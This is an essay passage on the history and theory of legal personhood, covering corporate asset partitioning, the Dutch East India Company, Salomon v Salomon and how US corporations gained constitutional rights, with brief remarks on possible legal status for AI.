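# How corporations, ships, trusts and rivers gained legal rights, and whether AI will follow

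## What it means for the law to treat something as a person

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or owe duties in its own name. Every human being is one under modern human rights law. Companies, universities, cities and states are also legal persons, as are temple deities and rivers in some countries. Companies and rivers can't appear in court or sign contracts themselves, so people have to act for them, and lawyers since Roman times have devised several ways of arranging this. Legal theorists paid little attention to the subject for much of the twentieth century, but questions about animals, rivers and artificial intelligence have revived interest in it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, and some American states have since passed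 laws that rule out such a status.

A small debt can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023), a survey by a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, uses the example of Maria, who owes money to Ali. Both are natural persons, the legal term for human beings. Maria has a duty to pay Ali, and that duty gives him a matching right to be paid. If she fails to pay, Ali has standing, which means a court will hear his claim. His neighbour does not have standing. If the creditor were a furniture shop instead of Ali, it would be a juridical person, a legal person that is not a human being, and the debt would work the same way.

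Lawyers use the term "legal capacity" in two senses. In continental private law it means the ability to hold rights at all, which Ali would have even if he were a baby who had inherited the claim from his grandmother. In disability law it usually means the power to make one's own legal decisions, such as letting Maria pay next year, and a baby does not have that power.

Legal theorists also disagree about why Ali has a right. According to the will theory, he has it because he controls Maria's duty and can insist on payment or waive it. According to the interest theory, he has it because her duty serves his interests. Both theories give rights to an adult creditor like Ali, but they differ on babies and dogs. *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, an earlier chapter by Kurki, draws the uncomfortable conclusion that infants have no rights under the will theory.

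### Personhood in parts

Lawyers have mostly treated legal personhood as all or nothing. On this view, anything that holds a right or owes a duty is a person, and everything else is a thing. Kurki calls this the Orthodox View and gives several reasons to doubt it. Animal welfare statutes protect animals in ways that look like rights on the interest theory, yet few lawyers count animals as persons. A Virginia statute gives rights to bicycles and gives small delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian", but a driver who crushed a robot would presumably owe compensation to its owner, not to the robot. Holding rights in private law also seems insufficient for personhood. Kurki imagines a woman, Solveig, who may own property and make contracts but whom anyone may hit or kill without consequence, and it would be strange to call her a legal person.

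Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, borrows from the way lawyers explain ownership. Owning a house means having a collection of powers and protections, and an owner can lack some of them, such as the power to demolish a historic building, and still own the house. Legal personhood likewise consists of separable parts, called incidents, such as owning property, making contracts, suing or being liable. Central cases of legal persons have all or nearly all of them. Kurki sorts the incidents by whether the holder must be able to act.

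| Kind of incident | What it covers | Infant | Adult of sound mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive: basic position | Protection of life, liberty and body; benefiting from contracts; owning property; immunity from ownership by others | Yes | Yes |
| Passive: remedies | Standing; the status of victim in criminal law; compensation for harm | Yes, through someone else | Yes |
| Active: competences | Making contracts and managing one's other rights without a representative | No | Yes |
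| Active: responsibility | Answering for crimes and for harm to others | No | Yes |

An infant can therefore own a house even though she cannot act as its owner. A human representative, her guardian, acts for her in law. Kurki describes the arrangement as a triangle made up of the infant, who benefits, the guardian, who manages, and a bundle of rights and duties in the infant's name. If the house brings an annual property tax, the duty to pay is nominally hers, but whoever is guardian that year has to make sure it is paid. The law needs some arrangement like this whenever it gives property to something that cannot act.

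Children acquire the active incidents of legal personhood later, and in stages. In Finland, for example, a child's custodians decide the child's religious affiliation until the child is twelve. From twelve, nobody can change it without the child's written consent. From fifteen, the child may join or leave a religious community with the custodians' written consent, and an adult decides alone.

Being human is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a legal person. A company, for instance, can own property, owe money and sue. In Kurki's example, a vet named Mary sets up Mary Inc. to run her practice. Mary still works alone, but she can now sign either for herself or for the company, and company law keeps her property and debts separate from the company's.

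The Roman slave was almost the reverse of the infant, who has basic legal protections but does no business. Roman law classed slaves as property, even adults of sound mind, and they lacked those protections. Yet a master could give a slave a fund to trade with, the *peculium*, which let the slave operate as more than a mere agent, though he had no legal personality (Chesterman 2026, *From Slaves to Synths?*). The Roman jurist Gaius discussed slaves under both persons and things, which suggests that he did not regard the two categories as exclusive. In the United States before the Civil War, slaves could not make enforceable contracts, but the criminal law held them responsible and they could appeal against their convictions.

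Other people have been neither full legal persons nor property. An outlaw in medieval England or Sweden lost his rights without becoming anyone's property. Shortly before the First World War, English judges held that Gwyneth Bebb could not become a solicitor because she was a woman, although the criminal law protected her like anyone else. Companies could then have a vote cast on their behalf in general elections, as Middle Templar's *Can a machine be a person* points out.

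Kurki admits that the Bundle Theory draws no sharp line between persons and non-persons, and he doesn't say how many incidents make something a person. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel would keep a simple test but make it stricter, so that only holders of fundamental rights count as persons. *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, by Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, also uses the idea of bundles, and presents legal personality as a category that holds them together. The lack of a sharp line is mostly helpful for studying history, because lawmakers seldom gave a non-human entity every incident, and a list of incidents lets historians record which ones were withheld.

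### Theories of the corporation, and Dewey's answer

For a long time lawyers argued more about what a corporation was than about what it could do. "Corporation" here covers towns, monasteries and universities as well as businesses. According to the fiction theory, only human beings are real persons, and a corporation is a name that lawyers treat as a person. The American philosopher John Dewey traced the idea to the thirteenth-century pope Innocent IV. Innocent reasoned that a cathedral chapter has neither body nor will, so the Church could not excommunicate it and could only excommunicate its members individually.

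Under the concession theory, a corporation's powers come from the state, which can therefore limit or refuse them. Supporters of the theory care more about the source of these powers than about whether the corporation is real. Dewey linked the theory to the rise of national states, whose rulers saw guilds, communes and religious congregations as rivals. Many writers conflate it with the fiction theory, though Dewey insisted that the two had nothing essential in common.

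The aggregate theory reduces the corporation to its members, or to the contracts among them, so the corporation's interests are really its members' interests. Banaś (2025), in *Ontology of Legal Personhood*, cites a modern version by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who wrote in 1976 that "the firm is not an individual".

The German jurist Otto von Gierke took the opposite position, the real-entity theory. He held that an organised group has a life and a will of its own, and that the state merely recognises something that already exists when it incorporates the group.

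Dewey (1926), in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, argued that the dispute over corporate personality rested on a mistake about definition. Each side assumed that a thing must have some inner property, usually a will, before the law could make it a person. They looked for a property that human beings and corporations share, and either found one or declared the corporation a fiction. Dewey proposed to define a legal person by the practical consequences of its having particular rights and duties. "Person", he wrote, "signifies what law makes it signify". Calling a company a person need not imply that it has a mind, just as calling a wine dry does not imply that it has the properties of a dry solid.

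His evidence was historical. Courts and legislatures had decided cases and passed laws without agreeing on what a legal person is, and sometimes without any theory of it. When people did appeal to a theory, it didn't determine which side benefited. Some lawyers called trade unions real persons in order to make them liable, and others did so to protect them from outside control. Some denied that unions were persons in order to hamper collective bargaining, and others did so to protect union property from liability. The fiction theory also served opposing aims. People could use it to keep a corporation small or to shield one from liability, on the argument that a body without a soul can hardly be guilty of a wrong.

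This is a strong argument against naming any one theory as the cause of a legal result, but weaker proof that the theories did not matter. *The Cyclical Transformations of the Corporate Form* (Avi-Yonah, 2005) follows the corporation from Rome to the multinational enterprise. Avi-Yonah finds that each time the corporation's role changed, lawyers returned to the same three theories (he merges fiction and concession), and each time the real-entity theory won and dominated the settled period that followed. If any theory can serve any side, as Dewey argued, we would not expect such a regular pattern. But the pattern does not show that the theory came first. Lawyers may have settled on it because it was the most convenient description of companies that managers already ran as separate enterprises.

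Most scholars followed Dewey or lost interest. In 1953 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reported a common opinion that the controversy was dead. According to Mark's *The Personification of the Business Corporation in American Law*, theorists and practitioners turned after the Second World War to organisational theory and the economics of corporate behaviour. *Theorizing the Firm* reports that some legal theorists still believe Dewey removed the need to look deeply into the nature of organisations. Banaś attributes the debate's revival to the new candidates for legal personhood. He also warns that what a corporation is and what a non-human legal person is were nearly the same question for centuries, but no longer are.

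The new candidates also show a weakness in Dewey's test. He excluded trees and molecules because they would behave the same with or without rights. A river also flows the same after a parliament makes it a legal person. But its new status changes what people may do to it, and it is not obvious why that should count for less than a change in the river's own behavior.

Scholars still disagree about the limits of what the law can make a person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales hold that a legal authority can make anything a person simply by deciding to. Kurki thinks there must be some limit, since nobody could say what it would mean to confer personhood on a particular sip of coffee. In his view, a legal person must at least be something for which things can go well or badly. A statute that names a river as a person would still be valid law, but scholars might do better to explain it as doing something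 other than giving the river rights.

### Usefulness and desert

If the nature of the corporation did not decide its legal status, the reasons people had for granting that status matter more. Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, divides such reasons into instrumental and moral ones. An instrumental reason is that legal personhood is useful to others, for instance because it simplifies trade or gives an injured customer someone to sue. A moral reason, which Chesterman calls "inherent", is that the entity itself deserves personhood. The usual view is that companies are legal persons for instrumental reasons alone. The Global Campus of Human Rights, for example, says the law recognises juridical persons "for their instrumental value". The emancipation of slaves and of married women had moral grounds. Chesterman judges that neither kind of reason yet justifies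 personhood for AI.

In practice, a grant of legal status can be an instrument that serves a moral purpose. Some American states let an owner leave money in trust for a pet. The pet benefits, but Kurki thinks the main motive is concern for the owner's bond with it. Chesterman sees personhood for rivers as a way to protect something that people value for its own sake. Kurki adds that the status can also be symbolic, expressing respect for a people who hold the river sacred. The reasons that a legislature or court gives for such a grant may not be its actual reasons.

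On a common reading of this history, non-human entities gained rights piecemeal and for convenience. This reading combines two claims. The first is that lawmakers granted individual rights as the need arose, such as ownership in one case and standing to sue in another, and seldom granted a full set. American corporations seem to fit this pattern. Lamoreaux and Novak, introducing a volume of essays on the history of these corporations, write that people formed them to hold property and go to court in a collective name, and that corporations never received the full range of human rights.

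The second claim, about convenience, is harder to test because almost every legal change is convenient for somebody. It is informative only if it means that the people who pressed for the change would have accepted any other legal device that worked as well. A merchant who wants to protect his house from a company's debts probably would. It would count against the claim if campaigners rejected an equally effective device because it did not recognize the entity itself, or if lawmakers granted legal personhood against the interests of everyone with money at stake.

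## How the business corporation became an owner and a debtor

Limited liability means that when a company cannot pay its debts, its owners lose no more than they put in, so a merchant's house is safe from his company's creditors. It is the best-known feature of the business corporation, yet English manufacturers built large firms without it until 1855. In *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, the American law professors Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) rank it second to the reverse protection, which keeps the company's property safe from its owners' private creditors. They call the two protections together asset partitioning.

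### Two creditors and a warehouse

Suppose Clara, David and Emma run a timber business and own its warehouse, worth $120,000, in equal shares. The business owes a sawmill $120,000. Clara also owes a private lender $120,000 after losses on the stock market. None of the three has any other property, and both creditors want their money.

If the law recognised no firms, the sawmill would have three debtors, each liable for the whole sum. Clara's third of the warehouse is worth $40,000, and the sawmill and the lender would have equal claims on it, so each would take $20,000. The lender would have no claim against David or Emma, but the sawmill would collect another $80,000 from them, for a total of $100,000.

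Now suppose the three had formed a company that owned the warehouse and owed the money to the sawmill. The sawmill has first claim on the warehouse, so it receives the full $120,000. The lender can take Clara's shares in the company, but they are worthless because the company's debts equal its assets. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) uses the term "entity shielding" for this protection of a company's assets from its owners' personal creditors.

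So far the lender has lost what the sawmill gained. Hansmann and Kraakman think the arrangement still makes most people better off, because creditors have less to find out. Without it, a careful sawmill would have to investigate the private finances of all three partners, and of any other business they had a stake in, and keep checking for as long as they owed it money. Even a single owner can benefit. If a company puts its hotels and its oil fields into separate subsidiaries, a firm that supplies the hotels with linen doesn't need to assess the oil business, and may offer better terms.

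Entity shielding in a company also stops an owner's personal creditor from breaking up the business. Suppose the business owes the sawmill only $30,000, which leaves $90,000 for the partners, or $30,000 each. Without entity shielding, Clara's lender could take her place as co-owner and force a sale of the warehouse. If a hurried sale brought in $90,000 instead of $120,000, each partner's share would fall to $20,000, and David and Emma would each lose $10,000 because of Clara's gambling. The lender could also threaten a sale to extract a payment. If the business is a company, the lender gets Clara's shares, which give him no more power over the business than she had.

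Limited liability deals with the opposite danger, that the business's creditors will pursue an owner's personal assets. If the business owed the sawmill $150,000 and David owned a house, the sawmill could sell the warehouse for $120,000 and pursue David for the remaining $30,000. If the debtor is a company, the sawmill bears that loss.

| | Co-owners without a separate entity | Company |
|---|---|---|
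| Owner of the warehouse | Clara, David and Emma | The company |
| Debtor of the sawmill | Each of the three, for the whole sum | The company |
| Sawmill collects (debt of $120,000) | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Clara's lender collects | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Can the lender force a sale of the warehouse? | Yes | Not with a third of the shares |
| Can the sawmill pursue David's house? | Yes | No |

### Why contracts would hardly do

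The partners could try to produce entity shielding by agreement. They would promise the sawmill to get a waiver from every private creditor, past and future, agreeing to rank behind the sawmill in any claim on the warehouse. Clara's existing lender already has a claim and would want payment for signing. Each waiver would also have to distinguish business property from private property, even though a timber business's stock changes every day.

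The larger difficulty is that Clara has a reason to cheat. A waiver makes her private loan more expensive, and she alone pays the difference, but she shares the benefit of cheaper business credit with David and Emma. She is most tempted when she is nearly insolvent and badly needs another loan. If she leaves the waiver out, the sawmill can't sue the lender, who promised it nothing. It can sue only Clara, who has no money. Nobody could police such promises among thousands of shareholders who constantly buy and sell their shares.

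Company law solves the problem by binding an owner's private creditors without their consent. Anyone who lends to Clara gets a claim on her shares but not on the company's property, and lenders can see from the company's name on the title that the property isn't hers. The rule has to be compulsory, because otherwise Clara could exempt a favoured lender and the sawmill would again have to check her loans.

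Limited liability is much easier to arrange by contract. The business is a party to every agreement with its suppliers, so it can add a clause in which they give up any claim on the owners' houses. The clause doesn't bind a pedestrian run over by the firm's cart, because he never agreed to it.

*Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) offers a rival account but acknowledges that Hansmann and Kraakman's theory has "unrivaled supremacy" among scholars of business law. The theory concerns what the law does for business today, whereas most of the first bodies to own property separately from their members were not businesses.

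### Towns, monks and firemen

Roman cities owned land and went to court in their own names, and some associations could do the same. The jurist Gaius wrote that a body with official permission could have common property, a common chest and a representative to act for it, as a city could. Ulpian, another jurist, added that money owed to the body was not owed to its members, and that they did not owe its debts. Some craft associations received this permission, as did some partnerships that collected taxes or worked mines. An ordinary business partnership had no such status and ended when a partner died.

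Roman emperors objected to some associations. After a serious fire in the city of Nicomedia in about 110, Pliny, who governed the surrounding province in what is now Turkey, asked Trajan to allow an association of 150 firemen. Trajan refused because such groups tended to turn into political clubs, and told Pliny to provide fire-fighting equipment instead.

In medieval Europe, monasteries, cathedral chapters, towns and guilds wanted to hold property for longer than a human life. If an abbey owned its land, rather than the abbot, his death left no question about who owned it next. But this deprived feudal lords of income, because they collected payments when a tenant died or left a child as heir, and an abbey did neither. In England, Edward I's Statute of Mortmain of 1279 prohibited transfers of land to religious bodies, though the Crown later sold licences allowing them. Parliament extended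 the restriction to towns and guilds in 1391.

Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that these bodies had entity shielding without anyone giving it much thought. Nobody owned an abbey, so presumably nobody thought a monk's creditors could seize its fields. Chesterman writes that early corporate personality served to provide continuity and limit risk, and continuity seems to fit the abbey better.

English judges eventually accepted a corporation that did not consist of its members. In the *Case of Sutton's Hospital* (1612), an heir tried to recover property that a rich man had left to found a charity, arguing partly that the charity did not properly exist. The judges upheld the charity. Watson (2025), in *The Foundations of Shareholder Capitalism*, dates the artificial legal person in English common law to this decision and stresses that such a person owes its existence to the state, not to its members.

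### The Dutch East India Company

Dutch merchants began trading with Asia in 1595 through partnerships that usually lasted for one expedition. When the ships returned, the partners sold the cargo, divided the proceeds and invited investors to join the next expedition. Merchants who invested in every Amsterdam expedition earned an average of 27 percent a year, as Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker found in *An Admiralty for Asia* (2010). These merchants had no obvious need for a new legal form. The States General, the highest political body of the Dutch Republic, pushed for a single company. The Republic was at war with Spain, and the States General believed that competition between Dutch cities was weakening the country overseas.

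The Dutch East India Company, or VOC, was chartered in 1602. The charter, translated in *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders, 2009), gave the company a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. It could build forts, keep soldiers, appoint judges and make treaties in the name of the States General. Any resident of the country could invest any amount and withdraw his capital after ten years.

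The VOC, which many writers call the first modern corporation, lacked some of a modern corporation's features in 1602. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) shows this from the company's financial records.

| Feature | Date | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| Transferable shares | 1602 | Present from the start |
| Limited liability for shareholders | 1602 | Present from the start |
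| Locked-in capital, which shareholders cannot withdraw | 1612 | The States General let the company ignore the liquidation due that year |
| Limited liability for directors | 1623 | The Amsterdam directors denied that they owed the company's debts |

The founders expected returning ships to pay for the next fleet, but the cost of warships and forts made that impossible. In 1608 a returning commander, Cornelis Matelieff, pointed out that the liquidation due in 1612 made the problem worse. Existing investors had no reason to pay for forts that would be useful only after that date, and new investors would not join a company that had failed to build them. He advised the States General to drop the liquidation.

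Isaac Le Maire, a former director, protested in 1609 that this would be illegal and unfair to shareholders. The directors tried to calm investors with dividends worth 162.5 percent of their capital, but the company was short of cash and offered most of the dividends in spices, which many shareholders refused. The States General approved the change in July 1612 anyway. An investor who wanted his money back now had to find someone to buy his shares.

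The company had a secure fund of its own by 1612, but it was not yet clearly a debtor. Its directors borrowed by signing bonds that pledged their own persons and goods. When the Middelburg branch fell behind with import duties in 1611, the provincial authorities threatened its directors with prison instead of seizing its property. Gelderblom and colleagues had earlier read the charter as protecting directors from the start, but changed their minds when they found surviving bonds.

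The directors tried several ways around the problem. In 1613 they persuaded shareholders to insure them against low revenue from that year's fleet. In 1617 all the directors signed a mutual guarantee of future debts and required their successors to sign it too, which would have been unnecessary if the company or its branches could have owed the money. By March 1623 the debt exceeded eight million guilders, enough to ruin every director. By then Middelburg had begun to issue bonds signed by its bookkeepers, without the usual pledge. When creditors asked who was liable, the Amsterdam directors answered in October 1623 that the signatories were not, and decided that future bonds would say so. A 1621 decision of the Dutch supreme court, which held the company and not its directors liable for a fraud by clerks, may have encouraged them.

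This is good evidence that convenience drove the process. The directors tried an insurance policy and a mutual guarantee first, which they would probably not have done if they had wanted recognition of the company for its own sake. Gelderblom and colleagues conclude that "legal form followed economic function", and add that societies which raised money through family and clan did not need the same form. But the change of 1612 was convenient for the directors and for a state at war, not for the shareholders, who lost their right to leave. In 1622 shareholders campaigned again, this time for published accounts and a say in choosing directors. The company promised accounts, but the directors obstructed the committee that was supposed to draft them.

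Historians disagree about why locking in capital needed a change in the law. *The Emergence of the Corporate Form* (Dari-Mattiacci, Gelderblom and colleagues, 2017) argues that partners could not fully enforce promises to leave money in a business, so the law in effect had to give the company a property right in that money. Hansmann and colleagues reply, in substance, that partners had long made enforceable promises of this kind to each other and needed special rules mainly to bind their private creditors. The first explanation seems to fit the VOC better, since the people trying to get their money out in 1612 were its own shareholders.

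The English East India Company, founded in 1600, took longer to obtain permanent capital. It raised money for separate voyages and then for fixed terms, and most accounts say that its capital became permanent under a charter that Oliver Cromwell granted in 1657. *The Legal and Political Foundations of Permanent Capital* disputes this. No copy of the charter survives, and the company's minutes suggest otherwise. Large shareholders who wanted the business to continue could also protect its capital by voting against liquidation, so it is hard to say how much of that protection came from the law.

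### The Bubble Act and its substitutes

By 1720 English promoters were selling shares in ventures of many kinds, often without a charter. In June of that year, before the autumn crash, Parliament passed the Bubble Act. It prohibited people from acting as a corporation, or issuing transferable shares as if they were one, without authority from the Crown or Parliament. Historians commonly trace the act to the South Sea Company, whose directors wanted to stop smaller schemes from competing for investors' money.

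Charters remained expensive and uncertain, so lawyers devised a substitute. Investors signed a "deed of settlement", a contract that set out their shares and appointed managers, and trustees held the property for them. According to Watson, the trust partly separated the business fund from the investors' own property, but courts still treated the investors as partners who owed the firm's debts. Lawsuits were also awkward, because the firm was not a single legal person that could sue or be sued. A court might expect every member to be named, and membership changed whenever somebody sold a share.

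England had nearly a thousand joint-stock companies by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders. They put "Limited" after their names and printed warnings on their stationery. In 1852, judges held that a clause limiting shareholders' liability was effective if the company put it in its contract with the creditor. In 1854, judges held that a clause in the company's own founding deed was not enough, even if the creditor knew about it.

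This record makes the corporation look less essential than one might expect, but it doesn't refute Hansmann and Kraakman. The unincorporated companies relied on trust and partnership law, and Hansmann and Kraakman count both as organisational law, alongside company law. English partnership law had given a firm's creditors first claim on its property since about the late seventeenth century. But the unincorporated companies lacked a convenient way to sue and reliable protection for their shareholders.

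In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith complained that company directors could not be expected to look after other people's money as carefully as their own. Parliament repealed the Bubble Act in 1825, but a business still needed special permission to become a corporation.

### Incorporation by filling in a form

American state legislatures also chartered companies one at a time, and promoters had to lobby for each charter. New York passed a general law for manufacturers in 1811, when a trade embargo and the threat of war had made Americans anxious to produce their own cloth, glass and metal goods. Five or more people could form a company by filing a certificate, with capital of up to $100,000 and a life of up to twenty years. Many opponents of corporations had attacked charters as privileges for the well connected, and the law partly met that objection because anyone who satisfied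 its conditions could use it.

In England the demand came partly from people worried about fraud. A parliamentary committee under William Gladstone, the future prime minister, investigated dishonest companies and recommended public disclosure. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required larger companies to register and publish information about themselves. In return they became corporations and could own property and sue in their own names. Their members remained liable for the debts, so for eleven years a registered English company had entity shielding without limited liability.

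Supporters of limited liability, including the philosopher John Stuart Mill, argued that it would let people of modest means invest without risking everything they had. Many established merchants and manufacturers opposed it, as did the economist J. R. McCulloch, who expected it to encourage reckless speculation at the expense of creditors. Most members of a royal commission opposed the change in 1854, but Parliament passed the Limited Liability Act the following year. A company needed at least 25 shareholders and had to put "Limited" in its name, so that creditors would know its shareholders' liability was limited. In 1856 Parliament reduced the minimum to seven shareholders.

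Other places were slower to settle on the same rule. In California, from 1849 until 1931, a person with five percent of a corporation's shares was liable for five percent of any debts it could not pay. Shareholders in many American banks could lose their investment and the same amount again. Hansmann and Kraakman take this variety as a sign that the costs and benefits of limited liability are fairly evenly balanced. Entity shielding, by contrast, is part of every standard form of business organisation today.

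### The bootmaker's company

The law required a company to have seven members but did not settle whether they all had to be real investors. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a new company in 1892. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five of his children held one each. The company also owed him £10,000 of the price, secured on its property. Salomon was therefore its owner, its manager and a creditor with priority over ordinary suppliers.

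The company soon failed, and its assets did not cover both the secured debt and the roughly £7,700 it owed to unsecured creditors. Its liquidator argued that Salomon should pay the unsecured creditors himself, and the lower courts agreed. The trial judge treated the company as Salomon's agent. The Court of Appeal thought Salomon had abused a statute that Parliament meant for seven genuine participants, not for one man and six relatives who did as he wished.

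In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the decision. Salomon had met the statutory requirements, and the judges refused to add one about the members' independence or motives. The company was legally a separate person from its shareholders, so Salomon was not liable for its debts. He could also enforce his secured claim against it like any other creditor. A one-man business could now take the legal form of the East India companies without raising capital from strangers.

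Lord Briggs strengthened this reading in a 2022 UK Supreme Court case. He found two ideas in *Salomon*, the company as a separate entity and the company as an abstract equivalent of its shareholders, and held that the first had "clearly prevailed over time". Watson uses the passage against Hansmann and Kraakman, who treat legal personality as a convenient label for several useful rules. She argues that they have the order wrong, because the state first makes a company a legal person, and only then can the company own property and keep creditors away from it. In *Reining in Big Tech Corporations*, Watson (2026) draws the political conclusion that very large technology companies are creations of the state and not merely private contracts.

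Watson is right that contracts alone did not produce the modern company, but it is less clear that legal personality has to come first. Trustees held a separate business fund for English investors throughout the eighteenth century, and civil-law countries also recognise separate funds that are not legal persons. Personality may be the tidiest way to partition assets without being the only way.

### When courts look behind the company

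After *Salomon*, creditors had to worry that an owner would take money out of a failing company, or give it almost nothing to begin with, and leave them with the loss. To protect creditors, courts can reverse transfers that an owner made to cheat them and rank the owner's loans to the company behind other debts. Some countries also require a minimum amount of capital. The most drastic remedy is veil piercing, in which a court disregards the separation between a company and its owners, usually to make the owners liable for the company's obligations.

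English judges rarely disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell his house, changed his mind and transferred it to a company that he controlled. The court ordered him and the company to complete the sale. The UK Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), where Lord Sumption confined it to people who use a company to evade an obligation they already have. On that view, forming a company to avoid personal liability for future debts is not an abuse, because that is the purpose of limited liability.

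American courts ask more broadly whether the owner treated the company as a separate body and whether respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. They look for things like mixed bank accounts, missing records and too little capital. The results are hard to predict. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The defendant had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance the law required. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make him personally liable, and that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

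A sawmill can charge more, ask for security or refuse to deal with a company that has no money, but an accident victim such as the pedestrian never chose the company and could not have bargained with it. Hansmann and Kraakman defend limited liability towards contractual creditors but call its extension to such victims a historical accident. They suggest that it survived partly because claims large enough to bankrupt a corporation were rare in the nineteenth century. They would prefer shareholders to be liable for unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings, much as Californian shareholders once were for all of a corporation's debts.

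## How corporations won constitutional rights case by case

The United States Constitution does not mention corporations, but American companies have constitutional rights to free speech, equal protection of the laws and freedom from unreasonable searches. A timber company can own a warehouse or borrow from a sawmill without these rights. Judges recognised these rights one at a time over two centuries, often in cases where a company was trying to escape a tax or a regulation.

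### Two boxes of silver

In 1805 Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, a privately owned bank that Congress had chartered in 1791. The Bank refused to pay, hoping to bring the dispute before the Supreme Court. In April 1807 the tax collector, Peter Deveaux, had two boxes of silver coins worth about $2,000 taken from the branch. The Bank expected Georgia's judges to favour Georgia, so it sued in federal court. Federal judges could hear disputes between "citizens of different states", but it was unclear whether a bank could be a citizen.

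The Bank's lawyer, Horace Binney, argued that the real parties were its members, who were certainly citizens. Justice William Johnson rejected this in the lower court. He described the Bank's president and directors as "totally sunk in their corporate state of existence", so their home states made no difference. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, reproduces the passage in *Circuit Court Opinions*.

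The Supreme Court reversed his decision in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* (1809). Chief Justice John Marshall agreed that a corporation is "certainly not a citizen", but held that judges could look past its name to the people it represented. He did not explain who those people were. Under an earlier ruling, a single member from Georgia would have kept the case out of federal court. In *We the Corporations* (2018), the law professor Adam Winkler says he thinks the Bank probably had a shareholder in Georgia, but Marshall accepted the Bank's statement that the petitioners were citizens of Pennsylvania.

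Ten years later the Court protected a corporation that had no shareholders. New Hampshire had taken control of Dartmouth College by rewriting its charter, adding state-appointed overseers and giving its property to new trustees. The old trustees sued under the Constitution's ban on state laws that impair contracts. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) the Court held that the charter was a contract, and that the college was a private institution because its founder and other private donors had paid for it. The donors no longer had any interest in the money, so Marshall reasoned that the corporation stood in their place. Justice Joseph Story pointed out that a state could reserve the power to amend a charter when it granted one, and many states then did so.

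Checking every shareholder's citizenship became impractical once companies owned shares in each other. In *Louisville, Cincinnati & Charleston Railroad v. Letson* (1844), a New Yorker sued a railroad whose shareholders included a bank and an insurance company, each with New York shareholders of its own. Under *Deveaux*, those New York shareholders would have kept the case out of federal court. The Court instead treated the railroad itself as a citizen of the state that had chartered it. In the 1850s the justices went back to looking at shareholders, but presumed that they all lived in the chartering state and allowed no evidence to the contrary. Blair and Pollman note in *The Derivative Nature of Corporate Constitutional Rights* (2015) that this presumption kept the convenience of *Letson* while preserving the idea that a company's citizenship came from its shareholders.

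### Citizens in court but not in business

Companies also wanted the privileges that the Constitution gives citizens of one state when they visit another. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), an Alabama man refused to pay bills held by a Georgia bank, arguing that the bank could not make contracts outside Georgia. The bank claimed the rights of a citizen, but Chief Justice Roger Taney answered that if its members wanted to be treated as individuals doing business, they would have to pay its debts as individuals too. The bank still won, because the Court presumed that Alabama accepted contracts by out-of-state companies unless its law showed otherwise.

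The Court confirmed the refusal in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869). Virginia required insurers from other states to deposit bonds before doing business there, and it prosecuted an agent who sold policies for New York companies without a licence. The justices upheld his conviction because a corporation was not a citizen for this purpose. A New York insurer therefore counted as a citizen when it sued in federal court but not when it sold insurance in Virginia.

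### A tax case and its headnote

The Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, forbids states from denying "any person" the equal protection of the laws or taking a person's property without due process. It was meant mainly to protect freed slaves, but California's railroads soon used it to fight a tax. The state let other taxpayers, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages from the taxable value of their property, so the railroads refused to pay.

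Roscoe Conkling, a former senator, argued the first of these cases before the Supreme Court in 1882. He had served on the committee that drafted the amendment, and he produced its unpublished journal as evidence that the drafters had chosen the word "person" to include corporations. According to Winkler, this was untrue, and the committee never made the change in wording that Conkling described. The case ended without a ruling.

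Justice Stephen Field, who had written the Court's opinion in *Paul*, heard the railroads' cases in the lower court and ruled for them on a different ground. He held that the amendment protected the people who made up a corporation, and that they should not lose this protection by joining it.

Another of the cases, *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company*, reached the Supreme Court in 1886. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations. "We are all of opinion that it does," he said. They then decided the case on a different ground, that a state board had included the fences along the tracks in its valuation although California law left fences to local officials. Nobody could separate the tax on the fences from the rest, so the whole assessment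 was invalid.

Waite's remark appears only in the headnote, a summary with no legal force that the court reporter adds to a decision. The reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, wrote to Waite to check his note. Waite confirmed that it was accurate and left Davis to decide whether to print it, since the justices had "avoided meeting the constitutional question in the decision". Davis included it and opened his summary by stating that the railroads were persons under the clause. In its report of later California tax cases, the U.S. Supreme Court described the constitutional questions in *Santa Clara* as "argued (and not decided)".

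The justices evidently agreed with Waite, so Davis did not invent the rule. In *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* (1888), Field wrote for the Court that the word "person" included private corporations, which were "merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose". Oddly, later judges cited *Santa Clara* as a precedent, although it contained no reasoning on the question.

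The right was valuable. In a 1910 case published on Justia, the Southern Railway sought to recover $22,458.36 it had paid under an Alabama tax on out-of-state companies. The Supreme Court held that Alabama could not impose the tax on a company already established there unless local companies paid it too. Between 1868 and 1912 the Court decided 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases about corporations and 28 about African Americans, according to a count that Winkler cites. The count includes cases that companies lost.

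### Searches and self-incrimination

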